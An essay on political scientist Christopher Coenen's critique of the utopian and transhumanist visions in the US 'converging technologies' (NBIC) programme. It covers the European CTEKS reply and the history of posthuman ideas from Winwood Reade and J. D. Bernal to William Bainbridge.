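# Christopher Coenen's critique of utopian visions in the converging technologies (NBIC) debate

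## The American report, the European reply and Coenen's part in the debate

Christopher Coenen is a German political scientist who studies the visions of the future that accompany new technology. He leads a research group at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe and is the lead editor of the journal *NanoEthics*. According to ITAS's page *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*, he worked from 2002 to 2009 at the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises the federal parliament. During that time, officials and scholars in the United States and Europe were discussing "converging technologies", fields of research that increasingly enable one another or merge. A 2002 US report named four such fields, nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC), and promised that together they would greatly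 improve human performance. A European expert group responded in 2004 with its own programme.

Coenen argues that transhumanist ideology shapes new fields of science and technology while they are still forming. In *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities*, Coenen (2014) gave nanotechnology, converging technologies and human enhancement as the major examples. He argued that scholars often need to engage more closely with transhumanism, as an ideology and as a movement, to make sense of these fields at all.

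Some of this vocabulary needs explaining. Technology assessment, Coenen's own trade, is research that advises parliaments and the public on the consequences of new technology. Human enhancement means the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond what counts as normal or healthy: a prosthetic hand for an amputee is therapy, while an implant that sharpened a healthy person's memory would be enhancement. Transhumanism is the worldview and movement that wants science to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, death included. Coenen uses "posthumanism" for the current of thought that seeks to create non-human beings cognitively superior to humans. (Scholars in the humanities also use the word for an academic critique of humanism, which is a different matter.)

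### The American report

The computer and entertainment industries made "convergence" a fashionable word in the 1990s, when telephones, screens and computers began to merge into single devices. Advocates of nanotechnology soon borrowed it. In a 1999 workshop report of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the futurist James Canton predicted that nanotechnology would converge with computers, networks and biotechnology and offer "powerful new choices never experienced in any society at any time". Coenen, Rader and Fleischer quoted this prediction as an early sign of the tone to come in their December 2004 conference report, *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*.

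On 3 and 4 December 2001 the NSF and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop on the subject at the request of the federal subcommittee responsible for nanoscale research. Mihail Roco, an engineer who led the NSF's work on nanotechnology, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the same agency, edited the results and published them in June 2002, together with contributions received after the meeting, as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Further workshops followed, and a loose network of officials, scientists and firms grew around them. Coenen and others call this network the NBIC initiative. It was a by-product of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal funding programme, but was never an official programme itself.

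Roco and Bainbridge's volume defines convergence as the "synergistic combination" of four "provinces" of science and technology: nanoscience and nanotechnology; biotechnology and biomedicine, including genetic engineering; information technology; and cognitive science, including cognitive neuroscience. Researchers could combine two, three or all four of them.

The organisers based their case for convergence on the structure of matter. Everything material consists of atoms and molecules, and the properties of larger things emerge from how these are arranged at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. They believed that nanoscience now made it possible to understand and control matter at that scale, and so closed the last gap between the sciences of the small and the sciences of the large. Researchers could then organise knowledge according to nature's own hierarchy and overcome the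 fragmentation that specialisation had caused. They expected knowledge and technology to converge together, each speeding up the other.

The argument relies mainly on the step from common matter to common science. Brains consist of molecules, but being able to manipulate molecules does not mean understanding thinking, still less a society of thinking people. The organisers nevertheless meant their unity of science to extend to both, and the promises in the volume depend on it.

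The promises come from several people, and the most general are in the editors' own overview. Roco and Bainbridge expected "fast, broadband interfaces directly between the human brain and machines", which would transform factory work, control cars, ensure military superiority and make new sports and art forms possible. They also expected control over the genetics of humans, animals and crops, and thought that a "widespread consensus about ethical, legal, and moral issues" would form in the process. They thought old customs and ethics would persist in some areas of life, but found it hard to say which. For brain implants and the role of robots in society, they thought "perhaps wholly new ethical principles" would apply.

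The overview also describes a possible "new renaissance" in the twenty-first century, based on an understanding of matter from the nanoscale up to the human brain. The century could end in "world peace, universal prosperity" and a higher level of compassion. Billions of networked people might come to resemble a single interconnected brain, or a larger kind of organism. The editors present much of this only as what convergence could bring about, but it was still remarkable in a volume sponsored by two arms of the US government.

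The editors raised the prospect of a predictive science of society that would permit "advanced corrective actions". The best-known statement of their purpose, to "interdict undesirable behaviors before they cause significant harm to others", comes from one contribution to the report, by Gerold Yonas and Jessica Glicken Turnley. Coenen and colleagues combined the two passages into a single promise, which makes the editors sound more like social engineers than their own words do.

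Other contributors went into more detail than the editors, or made odder proposals. One passage describes an imagined new sense, the "Giant UpLoad Process" or GULP, with which a person could take in a whole book at once and then reason with its contents and refer to them. But it describes the making of new sensory organs as still in a "nascent state", with cochlear and retinal implants as promising beginnings. Bainbridge, writing as a contributor with Gary Strong, recommended memetics, the study of ideas as units that copy themselves and spread somewhat as genes do. In the volume from the second workshop, held in February 2003, he predicted that a social science modelled on biology "will allow us to engineer culture". In the same volume, Canton mentioned eugenics and the misuse of the technologies by autocratic regimes, but still considered it inevitable that enhancement and designed evolution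 would become tools for shaping societies. Some contributions were more sober, and Coenen and colleagues singled out one from 2002 by the sociologist Sherry Turkle.

### The European reply

The European Commission's foresight newsletter of June 2003 reported on the American conferences and announced an expert group to deal with the questions they had raised. Kristine Bruland, a historian at the University of Oslo, chaired the group of 25 people from many countries and disciplines. It came together in December 2003, met formally four times between February and June 2004, and delivered its report in July. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, wrote the text as the group's rapporteur. The title page has a chain of prefixes that begins with the American "Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno" and continues through "Socio", "Anthro" and "Philo" to "Urbo" and "Orbo". Coenen and colleagues suspected some mischief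 in this.

In *Converging Technologies*, Nordmann (2004) reprinted three of the more futuristic American passages, the GULP sense among them, under the heading "Starting the discussion", but spent little time refuting them. The group replied mainly through its definition of converging technologies. Its members had noticed that the titles of such programmes name a goal and then list the disciplines that are to serve it. In the American title, the goal is improved human performance. A Canadian foresight report of 2003 made "bio-health, eco and food system integrity and disease mitigation" the goal and added ecological science to the disciplines. A Norwegian researcher proposed converging technologies for waters in which salmon thrive, with salmon genomics and economics among the contributing fields.

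Based on this pattern, the group defined converging technologies as "enabling technologies and knowledge systems that enable each other" in pursuit of a common goal. An enabling technology makes a wide range of developments possible and is not tied to a single use. Nanotechnology supplies biotechnology with new probes and sensors, biotechnology supplies nanotechnology with the cell's mechanisms of recognition and transport, and information technology supplies both with computing power and models. Under this definition, such mutual help counts as convergence only when it serves a common goal. The American programme is then one agenda among many, and it makes sense to ask who chooses the goal.

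The group called its approach Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society, or CTEKS. It proposed a procedure for setting goals rather than a single master goal. Scientists, social scientists, scholars from the humanities and other interested parties would meet in workshops, look for problems worth solving, and draw up research programmes to address them. The group's examples were modest by American standards: natural language processing, the treatment of obesity, and "intelligent dwelling".

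The group wrote four scenarios for Europe in 2020 to find out which needs would last. The scenarios differed in how much public resistance to technology mattered, whether Europe cherished its cultural diversity, and whether it put growth above social and environmental justice. Research on health, education and communications infrastructure generally had public support across the scenarios. Energy and the environment remained important in all four but were controversial in some. Human enhancement seemed the most sensitive topic, and society actively discouraged it in the scenario "Alternative Lifestyles".

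In this plan, the social sciences and humanities do more than comment on finished products. Nordmann counted them among the disciplines that enable the others, because game theory, statistical inference and the study of how innovations spread all feed into engineering, and economics and law shape the incentives. They were also to investigate limits. Engineers who work upwards from molecules assume that the solution to a problem lies in its physical basis. The group doubted this for cognition, meaning and social interaction, which arguably owe more to socialisation than to physical facts. This doubt is the group's most direct answer to the American argument from the unity of matter.

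The report applies the same caution to brain implants in a short piece of science fiction. The implants reach the market after successful tests and demand is high, but the results after two years are poor. One user in twenty never learns to reach the stored information, and another one in twenty loses access within three months. Of the rest, half can use the implant while doing something else, and half have to close their eyes or stop and concentrate. A few suffer brain damage or go mad. A voice-operated wristband that has been on sale for several years offers all the same services, and the implant fails. Nordmann used the story to challenge the assumption, shared by enthusiasts and critics of enhancement, that everybody will want or need a device once it works. He did not present it as a forecast.

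The story draws on a distinction that became the report's best-known formula. "Engineering of the mind" means making lasting changes to the brain's architecture through hard-wired interventions such as implants. "Engineering for the mind" means building tools that change how people find and process information, and leaving the brain to adapt. The report makes a parallel distinction for the body. The group recommended that research concentrate on engineering *for* mind and body, though it did not consider this harmless. Nordmann noted that the mind is an explicit or implicit design target either way, since new tools can produce new habits of thought, and he warned that people might surrender freedom and responsibility to "a mechanical world that acts for them".

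Two projects illustrate the difference between the programmes. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 44 professors were taking part in an Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, founded in March 2002, whose ultimate aim was a light battlesuit that would protect the wearer and add muscular strength. Nordmann conceded that it had received "particular, perhaps undue attention". At Lund University in Sweden, hand surgeons, physicists and cognitive scientists were working on an artificial hand that the wearer controls through brain signals and that sends back information about the surfaces it touches. The group reasoned that such a hand would be profitable on the open market only if it sold far beyond the small number of disabled customers, so military, entertainment and enhancement uses would have to follow, whereas a costly, individually fitted hand provided by a public health service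 could remain therapy. On this reasoning, the border between therapy and enhancement depends on who pays for a device as well as on what it can do.

The report ends with 16 recommendations. They include an office to build a CTEKS research community, a permanent observatory to monitor research on convergence, a stronger commitment to cognitive science, and a "strict line" between military ambitions and the development of these technologies in Europe. The group presented the report as a contribution to the Lisbon Agenda, the European Union's strategy for a competitive knowledge economy, so the Americans were not alone in having economic motives.

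### Already under way, or still to be instituted

Three years later, Nordmann (2007), in *Knots and Strands*, summarized the disagreement as two "credos". The American credo is "We need technological innovation to realize human potential", and the European one is "We need social innovation to realize technological potential".

On the first view, people have always used technology to make up for their physical and mental deficiencies, and NBIC convergence continues this, perhaps at a faster pace. Convergence, in this view, is already "out there", and policymakers can evaluate it, prepare for it and steer it a little, but cannot decide what it is for. Nordmann observed that Americans disagreed about how to assess or promote the development, but all believed it was already becoming a reality.

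On the second view there is no such continuous path. Technologies emerge from the interplay of technical capability, social conditions and the uses people make of them, and the vaguer the capability, the more room there is for choice. Convergence is then something people institute to direct new capabilities towards problems such as global warming or the supply of water and energy. Improved human performance could in principle be one of the goals, but it would have to compete with others such as clean water.

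Nordmann admitted the difficulty of describing a dispute in which he had been a leading party. Both sides look parochial to an observer, but both claim to speak for humanity, the Americans by appealing to human evolution and the Europeans by appealing to enlightenment and public deliberation. Nordmann himself had argued that the European approach was not at all regional. In a chapter that discusses a 2012 workshop in Edinburgh, Coenen compared the American and European formulas and drew a related conclusion, that anyone who analyses the concept of convergence is already taking part in governing the technologies through discussion.

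The contrast is also sharper in the 2007 article than in the 2004 report. In the report, Nordmann wrote that the one thing "for sure" was that convergent technologies would shape daily life in Europe. He left open how they would converge and to what end. The European group was about as confident as the Americans that the technologies would converge.

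## Coenen's objections to the two programmes and the replies

The European group presented its report at a conference in Brussels on 14 and 15 September 2004. Coenen reported on the event with Michael Rader and Torsten Fleischer, both of ITAS, and the three also assessed both programmes. They were much harder on the American one, the NBIC initiative. They credited it with starting the discussion, but called it a vehicle for "highly idiosyncratic ideas" and listed a series of faults. Coenen (2008) returned to most of these faults with far more material in *Konvergierende Technologien und Wissenschaften*, a background paper of more than 260 pages for TAB. He hardened some of the charges and softened others.

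### The charges against the American programme

The best-known charge is that the initiative showed "a lack of forthrightness" about its closeness to transhumanists and other radical futurists. Coenen and colleagues cited no passage when they made this charge, but Coenen did in 2008. Roco and Bainbridge's volume raises the question of evolution "transcending human cell, body, and the brain", and the editors treat the transfer of a person's consciousness to a machine as possible in their overviews.

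The two editors dealt with the question of transhumanist influence very differently. Roco reacted indignantly when people pointed to it. He told a Japanese interviewer in 2004 that the initiative planned to replace parts of the body with artificial materials and devices, but that he was not saying "we will turn humans into robots". Bainbridge described the network as the possible core of a new movement that could work with the transhumanists, and in 2006 he told a transhumanist conference that its members were the heroes of the future. Well-known transhumanists, including James Hughes, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, wrote for the initiative's later volumes. Nanowerk's English summary of Coenen's paper, *The debate about converging technologies* (2008), describes an attempt by "strong forces within the NBIC initiative" to form an "open alliance" with the transhumanist movement.

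By 2006 Bainbridge's alliance with the transhumanists was open, so the original charge of undisclosed ties fitted Roco much better than him. Coenen also thought that the closeness to transhumanism looked less unusual in hindsight, because transhumanist influence had since grown in academic ethics outside the initiative. He still found it odd that, among the other contributors to the initiative's volumes, only the conservative critic Nigel Cameron discussed the transhumanists' enthusiasm for it there. Coenen suspected a taboo, though he allowed that some scholars may simply have thought transhumanism not worth answering.

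Coenen and colleagues also objected that the initiative promised results without mentioning what they required. In their view, many of the expected breakthroughs presupposed knowledge and capabilities that would "very likely not be available in the foreseeable future". The "new renaissance", for example, depended on understanding the brain. Most of the visions relied on cognitive science, but the initiative discussed the limits of that field least. Outsiders could hardly check the state of the art, because defence agencies funded much of the research and commercial interests influenced many progress reports.

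Bainbridge later asked 26 contributors, whom he did not name, when they expected various visions to come true. Coenen translated a selection of the results:

| Expected by | Vision |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Many people carry a personalised computer system that understands their feelings and advises them |
| 2030 | Fast broadband interfaces connect the human brain directly to machines |
| 2050 | A predictive science of the behaviour of societies makes it possible to prevent disruptive events |
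| 2070 | Scientists can describe intentions, beliefs and feelings as well-defined computational processes |
| 2085 | Machines are functionally equivalent to a human brain |

A few respondents thought that some of the visions would never come true, and Bainbridge left these answers out of his results. He had also compiled much of the list himself, so it may lean towards his own interests. Still, people who expect a machine equal to the brain in 2085 are not claiming that it is close. The 2002 volume was bolder and placed its visions, including brain interfaces, ten to twenty years ahead. The objection has held up well for the brain, since that period ended in 2022 without brain interfaces that run factories or cars. It has held up rather badly for information technology, where the AI adviser predicted for 2025 is a fair description of the assistants that many people now have on their phones,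 at least if one is generous about "understands their feelings".

Coenen and colleagues counted a "technocratic understanding of society and culture" among the most serious flaws. They were criticising the promised predictive science of society with its "advanced corrective actions". The 2008 paper also cites a proposal by Gerold Yonas of Sandia National Laboratories, a government-owned centre for security research. His science of "Socio-tech" was meant to help predict and manipulate the behaviour of individuals, groups and whole societies, for instance against terrorism. Another example is the "Communicator", a proposed portable device that would convey knowledge and feelings quickly and neutralise personal and cultural prejudices. Coenen concluded that people objected to the way the initiative tied the technology to particular visions of society, not to speculation about technology, which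 a subject like this can hardly do without.

Coenen agreed with the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy that the initiative combined technocratic decisionism, the belief that those in charge can steer society as they choose, with technological determinism, the belief that society has to adapt to whatever technology brings. Together these beliefs leave planners a great deal of choice and everyone else very little. This objection has held up best because it rests on what the contributors wrote, whether or not any device ever works. But it does not apply to all of them equally. Respondents to Bainbridge's survey rated the benefit of the social technologies and the military applications lower than that of almost everything else.

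Coenen and colleagues also saw the influence of new government thinking on national security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first NBIC workshop took place less than three months later, and the resulting volume gives the military a lot of space. The idea of convergence is older, however. Canton had used it in 1999, and it came up repeatedly at a workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology in September 2000. Coenen noticed that several passages in the volume from that workshop, which Roco and Bainbridge also edited, reject the extreme futurism prominent in their next one. He found the change hard to explain, and suggested the attacks and the people involved as possible reasons. There were signs that most of the military content was added only after the attacks, and military participation later declined. The security climate may explain much of the first NBIC volume's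 tone, but it cannot explain the programme, since the idea behind it predates the attacks.

The charge that the initiative "largely avoided" ethical, legal and social questions needed the most correction. Four years later Coenen wrote that it seemed unjustified at first sight, since the National Science Foundation had funded work on such questions continuously since 2000 and respected philosophers and social scientists had contributed to the volumes. He then narrowed the complaint, writing that the initiative left the debate on enhancement mostly to advocates of enhancement, who ignored or distorted the existing research. Disabled people, for example, figure prominently in the promises of the first volume. Gregor Wolbring, a scientist and disability activist working in Canada, questioned the purely medical idea of disability at the first workshop, and the organisers did not involve him again.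 Coenen added that European research policy sometimes had the same blind spot.

### Engineering culture

The plan to merge the human sciences into one "hard" science is easiest to judge from Bainbridge's contribution to the second NBIC volume, "The Evolution of Semantic Systems". Coenen and colleagues called the contribution "a rather bizarre and polemical piece".

Bainbridge started from the analogy between ideas and genes that underlies memetics. If this analogy holds, researchers can study culture with the concepts of evolutionary biology and sort its products with the classification methods of information science. The survey gives 2030 as the date for such an approach and lists better research in the humanities and better marketing of music and literature among its expected benefits. Prediction was to come next, followed by control, the promised engineering of culture. As starting points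 he recommended memetics, research on the internet, Nietzsche's *The Birth of Tragedy* and Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*. Spengler's book is a strange foundation for an exact science, though it fits the biological theme because it treats civilisations as organisms that grow, age and die.

Coenen and colleagues had nothing against new quantitative tools, pointed out that biological concepts were well established in social science, and thought that even memetics might deserve attention. But they objected to the long-term goal of a single science, which they considered questionable and rather unrealistic, and to the polemics, which they thought would not bring scientists and humanists closer together. In 2008 Coenen turned to the politics of the idea, noting that the initiative's advocates of cultural engineering linked it directly to aims such as fighting terrorism and preserving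 American cultural dominance. They also wanted cognitive science to provide a scientific basis for technical interventions in the brain that would steer individual behaviour.

The proposal is weakest where it moves from comparing the spread of ideas to evolution to claiming that this spread can be controlled. Evolutionary theory explains how a population came to be as it is, but it rarely predicts what the population will look like much later. Breeders can steer evolution only because they decide which animals reproduce. Anyone who wanted to breed ideas would need similar power over which ideas people pass on, which would amount to censorship and propaganda. The criticism of the proposal therefore holds on both scientific and political grounds, but it applies to Bainbridge and a few allies. Most of the researchers who wrote about implants or nanomaterials had no part in the proposal.

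### A provocation or a forum

Some readers defended the 2002 volume as a pioneering work that had to provoke and that nobody should take too seriously. Coenen and colleagues replied by pointing to the second volume. By then the organisers had had time to respond to criticism and had added phrases such as "social responsibility" and "democratic rights", but the problematic ideas remained and some had become more radical. Phillip Bond, the under secretary for technology at the Department of Commerce, even suggested a research project on the language "that can best be used to advance our common cause". This search for better wording for the same plans suggests that they were not merely meant to provoke.

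Coenen later took this defence more seriously. Bond had spoken openly of a strategy of "hype and hope" to win attention in Washington, and had promised "the deaf to hear, the blind to see, every child to be fed". Nanotechnology had benefited from earlier excitement among futurists, so Coenen judged it quite rational to include risky visions in the programme. He also suggested that the early volumes might have been a deliberately bold sketch, with details to follow. These points make the initiative look shrewder but do little to answer the charge of concealment, since officials who use visions to attract support have a reason not to mention the obstacles.

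The philosopher George Khushf, who took part in the initiative, viewed it more favourably. He wrote that one could understand it as "a forum for exploring the future impact of all science and engineering", a passage that Coenen and colleagues quoted with some approval. They cited his work, along with that of Michael Gorman and Sherry Turkle, as evidence that parts of the NBIC community wanted a thorough analysis. Such a forum did develop, and in 2008 Coenen described the controversy over nanotechnology and convergence as a place where people debated the future of science and society in general.

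Khushf's description fits this wider debate better than it fits the initiative's own volumes. The more cautious contributors, including Khushf, published their worries about enhancement and political misuse mostly elsewhere, while Bainbridge, Canton and other enthusiasts set the initiative's direction. Coenen thought this had hurt the initiative. If it had built on the better work it already had, some critics would have found it harder to criticise, because many of them did little more than point to the transhumanists and the missing social science.

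### Sport as a lever

Ethicists defended the programme's goal more directly, and Coenen discussed their defence as a strategy. He argued that transhumanists and like-minded libertarian ethicists used the debate about sport to open the way to an "enhancement society", in which people would routinely improve their bodies and minds. Gene doping, the use of genetic techniques to raise athletic performance, was a good starting point because sport already aims at higher performance. Once enhancement is acceptable in sport, it becomes harder to reject at school or at work.

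Coenen used two contributions to a 2006 NBIC volume as examples. The British ethicist Andy Miah predicted that converging technologies and the genetic modification of athletes would make it almost impossible to define human nature or "enhancement" clearly, and that sport would have to adapt. Julian Savulescu, an ethicist at Oxford, went further and argued from justice. He reasoned that people's chances in life depend on their genes and on social and economic conditions, and that nobody deserves their luck in either. A rational policy should therefore guarantee everyone fair chances, whatever their genetic or financial inheritance. Savulescu concluded that fairness cannot be achieved without enhancement, in sport or in society as a whole, and that enhancement is not cheating, because striving for a better life is part of the human spirit.

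Coenen reported this argument without refuting it, and calling it a lever does not refute it either, since an argument can serve a strategy and still be right. Many egalitarians share Savulescu's premise about undeserved luck. His reasoning supports enhancement for people disadvantaged by that luck, paid for by others if necessary. Canton, however, thought the enhancement society inevitable because he expected masses of people to buy enhancements to improve their chances on the labour market. In such a market the rich buy first, and Bond himself listed a deeper divide between rich and poor among the legitimate worries about convergence. Where the benefit of an enhancement is being ahead of others, it also disappears once everyone has the enhancement. Savulescu's argument is therefore a reply to critics who reject enhancement as such, but not a defence of the programme that Canton and the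 Department of Commerce had in mind.

### Critics who believed the promises

Coenen sorted the critics of convergence and enhancement roughly by what they attacked. Some doubted that the visions were technically feasible and that their advocates were serious scientists, often pointing to science fiction. Others attacked the politics and the worldview, but several of them accepted much of what the futurists expected from technology.

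The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in Britain mainly questioned feasibility. In 2004 they judged that the initiative's ideas about cognitive science tended towards the unscientific and owed too much to science fiction. The President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had set up to advise him, attacked the worldview. Its fear, which makes sense only if the technologies might work, was of a "humanly diminished" Brave New World, after Aldous Huxley's novel, in which drugs, genetic engineering and nanotechnology only seem to improve people's lives.

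The ETC Group, a small but influential Canadian campaigning organisation, renamed the converging technologies "BANG", for bits, atoms, neurons and genes. It complained that the planners neglected health and environmental risks, developing countries and disabled people. It had called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research, but according to Coenen it did not oppose the technology in principle. Others went much further. Friends of the Earth placed the initiative in the tradition of eugenics and National Socialism, and the World Council of Churches spoke of blasphemous thinking.

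Coenen, Rader and Fleischer had used both lines of attack in 2004, but the two are hard to combine, because it is not obvious why anyone should fear visions that are fantasies. Coenen answered in 2008 that visions do harm long before anyone achieves them, because they take up attention. He argued that politicians, scientists and ethicists discuss remote or imaginary questions as if they were at least as important as urgent ones, and neglect current brain research or practical solutions in health care and environmental protection.

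Coenen also argues that utopian and apocalyptic futurists largely share the same assumptions about technology and drive each other on. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that self-replicating machines might destroy the world, a scenario he had taken from Eric Drexler, one of nanotechnology's great enthusiasts. Some religious critics, like the transhumanists, expected that humanity might split into different species. Each camp also confirmed the other's importance. Francis Fukuyama, a member of the President's Council, described transhumanism as one of the world's most dangerous ideas, and transhumanists often regarded the Council's members as reactionary fanatics. The NBIC initiative invited Cameron to its 2005 conference, which fit the transhumanists' habit of seeking public debate with selected conservatives, while other critics of posthumanism remained outside the debate.

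The shared assumptions are well documented, but the claim that the camps drive each other on rests on episodes like these, and Coenen did not measure whether either side grew because of the other. He also noted that most of the conflict had stayed within universities. His thesis is awkward for his own work because every critical study of extreme visions gives them more attention. He accepted this as unavoidable as long as research officials and ethicists promoted the visions or discussed them seriously.

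### The verdict on the European programme

Coenen and colleagues judged CTEKS much more favourably. They approved of its restraint and called the decision to develop an alternative instead of attacking the American report directly "a prudently chosen modus operandi". They also liked that the group had not rushed to take sides in the new dispute over free will and the brain, and that it valued the variety of methods in the social sciences.

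Coenen and colleagues were less satisfied with the details. They called the report "very good as a starting point", but wrote that "further reflection on and elaboration of some of the ideas would have been helpful". Much of it dealt with cooperation between disciplines, which matters in many fields and isn't specific to convergence. They also thought it unwise for Europe to define its approach only in opposition to a single American initiative, because the United States had its own critics of these visions and Europe shared many of the cultural traditions behind them. They recommended looking back at the debate about artificial intelligence in the late 1980s and early 1990s, since the NBIC debate was reviving many of its arguments. People had then distinguished between programs meant to replace human experts and those meant to support them.

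In 2008 Coenen still considered CTEKS a good framework for political and scientific debate, but he pointed out that the expert group had shared many of the American judgements about what was technically feasible, though not the most extreme ones. He also saw signs that such visions were entering European research policy. In an online article, a European Commission official working on nanotechnology and convergence had presented current projects as steps towards a possible "reconstruction" of the human being, and one project on neural prostheses was titled "Lord, let me see!". This is weak evidence, since the article dealt with medical aids for disabled people and the Commission's nanotechnology unit stated that its aim in medicine was to treat disease. However, the European Union was also funding an ethics project called ENHANCE, in which Savulescu worked with leading transhumanists at Oxford.

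## Posthuman visions as utopia and as a promise of salvation

Coenen found most of the extreme visions in the debate on human enhancement in British books from the decades around 1900, so he disagreed with the many Europeans who saw them as a product of American culture and its science fiction. He wrote book chapters on posthumanism and utopia in 2006, 2007 and 2009. The most detailed history is in *Transhumanism and its Genesis* (Coenen, 2014), where he also explains what he thinks the visions do for the people who hold them.

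Coenen drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Singer (2020) recalls that in 2001 Habermas still called the transhumanists a handful of freaked-out intellectuals whose fantasies of breeding humans were, for the time being, only good for a media spectacle. By 2017 a group of ethicists was warning in a manifesto that the transhumanist worldview had reached laboratories and universities. Habermas also wondered whether the fantasies were feverish imagination, serious predictions, a new kind of science fiction or "an expression of displaced eschatological needs". Eschatology is teaching about the last things, such as death, salvation and the end of history. Coenen pursued this last possibility, that people now expect from technology what they once expected from God.

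### From Reade to Bernal

Winwood Reade was a British explorer of Africa who corresponded with Charles Darwin. In 1872 he published *The Martyrdom of Man*, a history of the world that ends with a look into the future. Darwin had written a year earlier that the human body bears an "indelible" stamp of its lowly origin, and Reade hoped to get rid of it. "These bodies which now we wear belong to the lower animals", he wrote, and science would one day transform them by means that nobody could yet guess. People would then abolish disease and sin, invent immortality, travel from planet to planet and finally create worlds themselves. They would think and feel as one, like a primeval clan. In Coenen's view, this contains the core of transhumanism, though without any technology. Heil and Coenen (2013), in *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur*, name both the imperialist Cecil Rhodes and the Black American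 sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois as admirers of the book.

H. G. Wells, another admirer and a biologist by training, brought the idea closer to established science. In a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in 1902, he criticised the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who had planned a new order of society, for being unable to imagine anything higher than humanity. Wells found this understandable in someone who wrote before Darwin. But he thought people who had grown up with evolution had to accept that "man is not final", and he knew no question more fascinating than what would come after man. He imagined descendants who would stand on the Earth as on a footstool and reach out among the stars, but said little about how anyone would change their bodies.

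The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was more specific. In *Daedalus*, a 1923 talk, he introduced ectogenesis, the conception and growth of children outside the body, which Aldous Huxley later used in *Brave New World*. Haldane mostly thought in biological terms and over very long periods. In his view, such speculation helps people decide where human evolution should go and shows them how much they would have to learn first. He called pictures of the future myths, but added that "myths have a very real influence in the present".

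His friend J. D. Bernal, a physicist and, like Haldane, a communist, worked out the technical side. In his essay *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), Bernal imagined an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck in an accident, or whose body wears out beyond repair, and who must give up either his body or his life. Bernal reasoned that the brain is what counts and that it can live and think if supplied with fresh blood, so the physiologist should keep his brain and give up the rest of his body.

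Bernal then turned this emergency into the normal course of life. People would begin life by ectogenesis and spend up to 120 years on dancing, poetry and sex. Surgeons would then move their brains into cylinders with artificial limbs and senses. Electrical connections would join these brains into compound minds. New brains would take over the contents of old ones every few centuries, so that the members would feel immortal. Machinery would gradually replace the remaining living tissue, and in the end consciousness might turn "entirely into light". Bernal expected the mechanical man to look monstrous to anyone new to the idea, but saw him as the true heir of evolution and the normal human being as a dead end.

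Heil and Coenen distinguish this tradition from Enlightenment thought and from eugenics. Enlightenment thinkers hoped for longer lives and better minds, but did not want to replace the human body with something better. Eugenicists wanted the best human beings that nature allows, whereas Bernal wanted to go beyond nature's limits. Individual thinkers did not always keep these ideas separate. Wells held eugenic views, and at a symposium in the early 1960s Haldane and the eugenicist Julian Huxley discussed both selective breeding and technical changes to human nature.

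### From a brain in a cylinder to a person in a database

In 2004 Bainbridge published his own version in the collection *The Scientific Conquest of Death*. He wrote that people might come to regard their lives on Earth as "extended childhoods" before real life begins in cyberspace. They would experience the change from flesh to data as "liberation" and would have no more reason to mourn their bodies than a young eagle has to mourn its eggshell. They would travel the universe as information in a database that spans the stars, and make new bodies wherever they needed them.

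Coenen quotes this text directly after his account of Bernal's physiologist, and the two are strikingly similar. The abstract of *The earth as our footstool* (Coenen 2015) describes the visions as more or less unchanged since Bernal's time, apart from updates to the science and technology.

But replacing the brain with data changes the argument. Bernal's physiologist survives because his own brain keeps working. Bainbridge needs the additional claim that a person *is* a pattern of information, so that copying the pattern moves the person. Bernal came close to this claim when he let new brains take over the contents of old ones, but his thought experiment doesn't support it. Someone can agree that survival depends on the brain and still think that the database holds a copy of a person who has died. Coenen lists visions based on digital technology among the few parts of today's transhumanism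 that Bernal's generation lacked.

The politics have changed as well. Bernal's compound minds form a hierarchy in which some brains look after the others, while Bainbridge promises travellers "adventures of the spirit". Coenen maintains that the ideas are still collectivist underneath the current talk of individual choice. The NBIC editors' image of humanity as a single interconnected brain supports him. He gets much less support from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of posthuman life, which Hauskeller (2012) quotes at length in *Reinventing Cockaigne* and which features an individual who has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever and has invented new forms of art.

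### A utopia that never arrives

Classical utopias such as Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) and Tommaso Campanella's *City of the Sun* set out a complete design for a better society, including how it would organise property, work and government. Campanella's citizens also practise selective breeding, but they do so to produce healthier people, not a new kind of human.

Wells rejected this and demanded that a modern utopia be "not static but kinetic", a stage in a long ascent. In the last scene of a 1936 film he scripted, when someone asks the hero whether there will ever be rest, he answers that individuals get enough of it when they die, but that humanity must go on, "conquest beyond conquest". Bernal was more scornful of the older utopians. In his future, they live happily on Earth in a "human zoo", while cyborg scientists in space watch over them without their knowledge.

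Wells had a liberal reason for his position. He feared that a perfectly ordered society would crush individual freedom, and in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) he invented insect-like beings who are peaceful and rational but operate on some of their young to make them fit for servitude. But a utopia without a final state is hard to criticise. Readers can ask of both More's and Bernal's utopias whether the rules are fair and who does the unpleasant work, but any defect they find in Bernal's could disappear at the next stage.

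Coenen calls transhumanism "quasi-Utopian" and also an "ideology of extreme progress". The second label fits better, since transhumanism does not end in a model society. Its founders also wanted to change society. Wells wanted a world state, and Haldane and Bernal were fighting the British establishment and the churches, partly through their visions of new bodies. The idea of changing human beings instead of society fits the NBIC overview better, because its editors expected peace and prosperity to follow from convergence itself. Coenen thinks it matters a great deal that the early visionaries attacked those in power, whereas transhumanism has since become popular with some of the most powerful people in the computer industry.

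Hauskeller uses "utopia" more broadly, for dreams of a better or perfect world, and so traces a much longer history. His title refers to Cockaigne, the medieval land where food falls from the sky and nobody gets sick or dies. He also includes the Golden Age of Greek myth and the alchemists' elixir of life. In his view, utopias began to aim at changing the human condition with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627). Bacon's islanders experiment on animals to find out "what may be wrought upon the Body of Man", which could mean enhancement or simply medicine. Hauskeller shows convincingly that the wishes are ancient, but Coenen's starting point better suits the more specific belief that the human body is obsolete, which Coenen ties to the theory of evolution.

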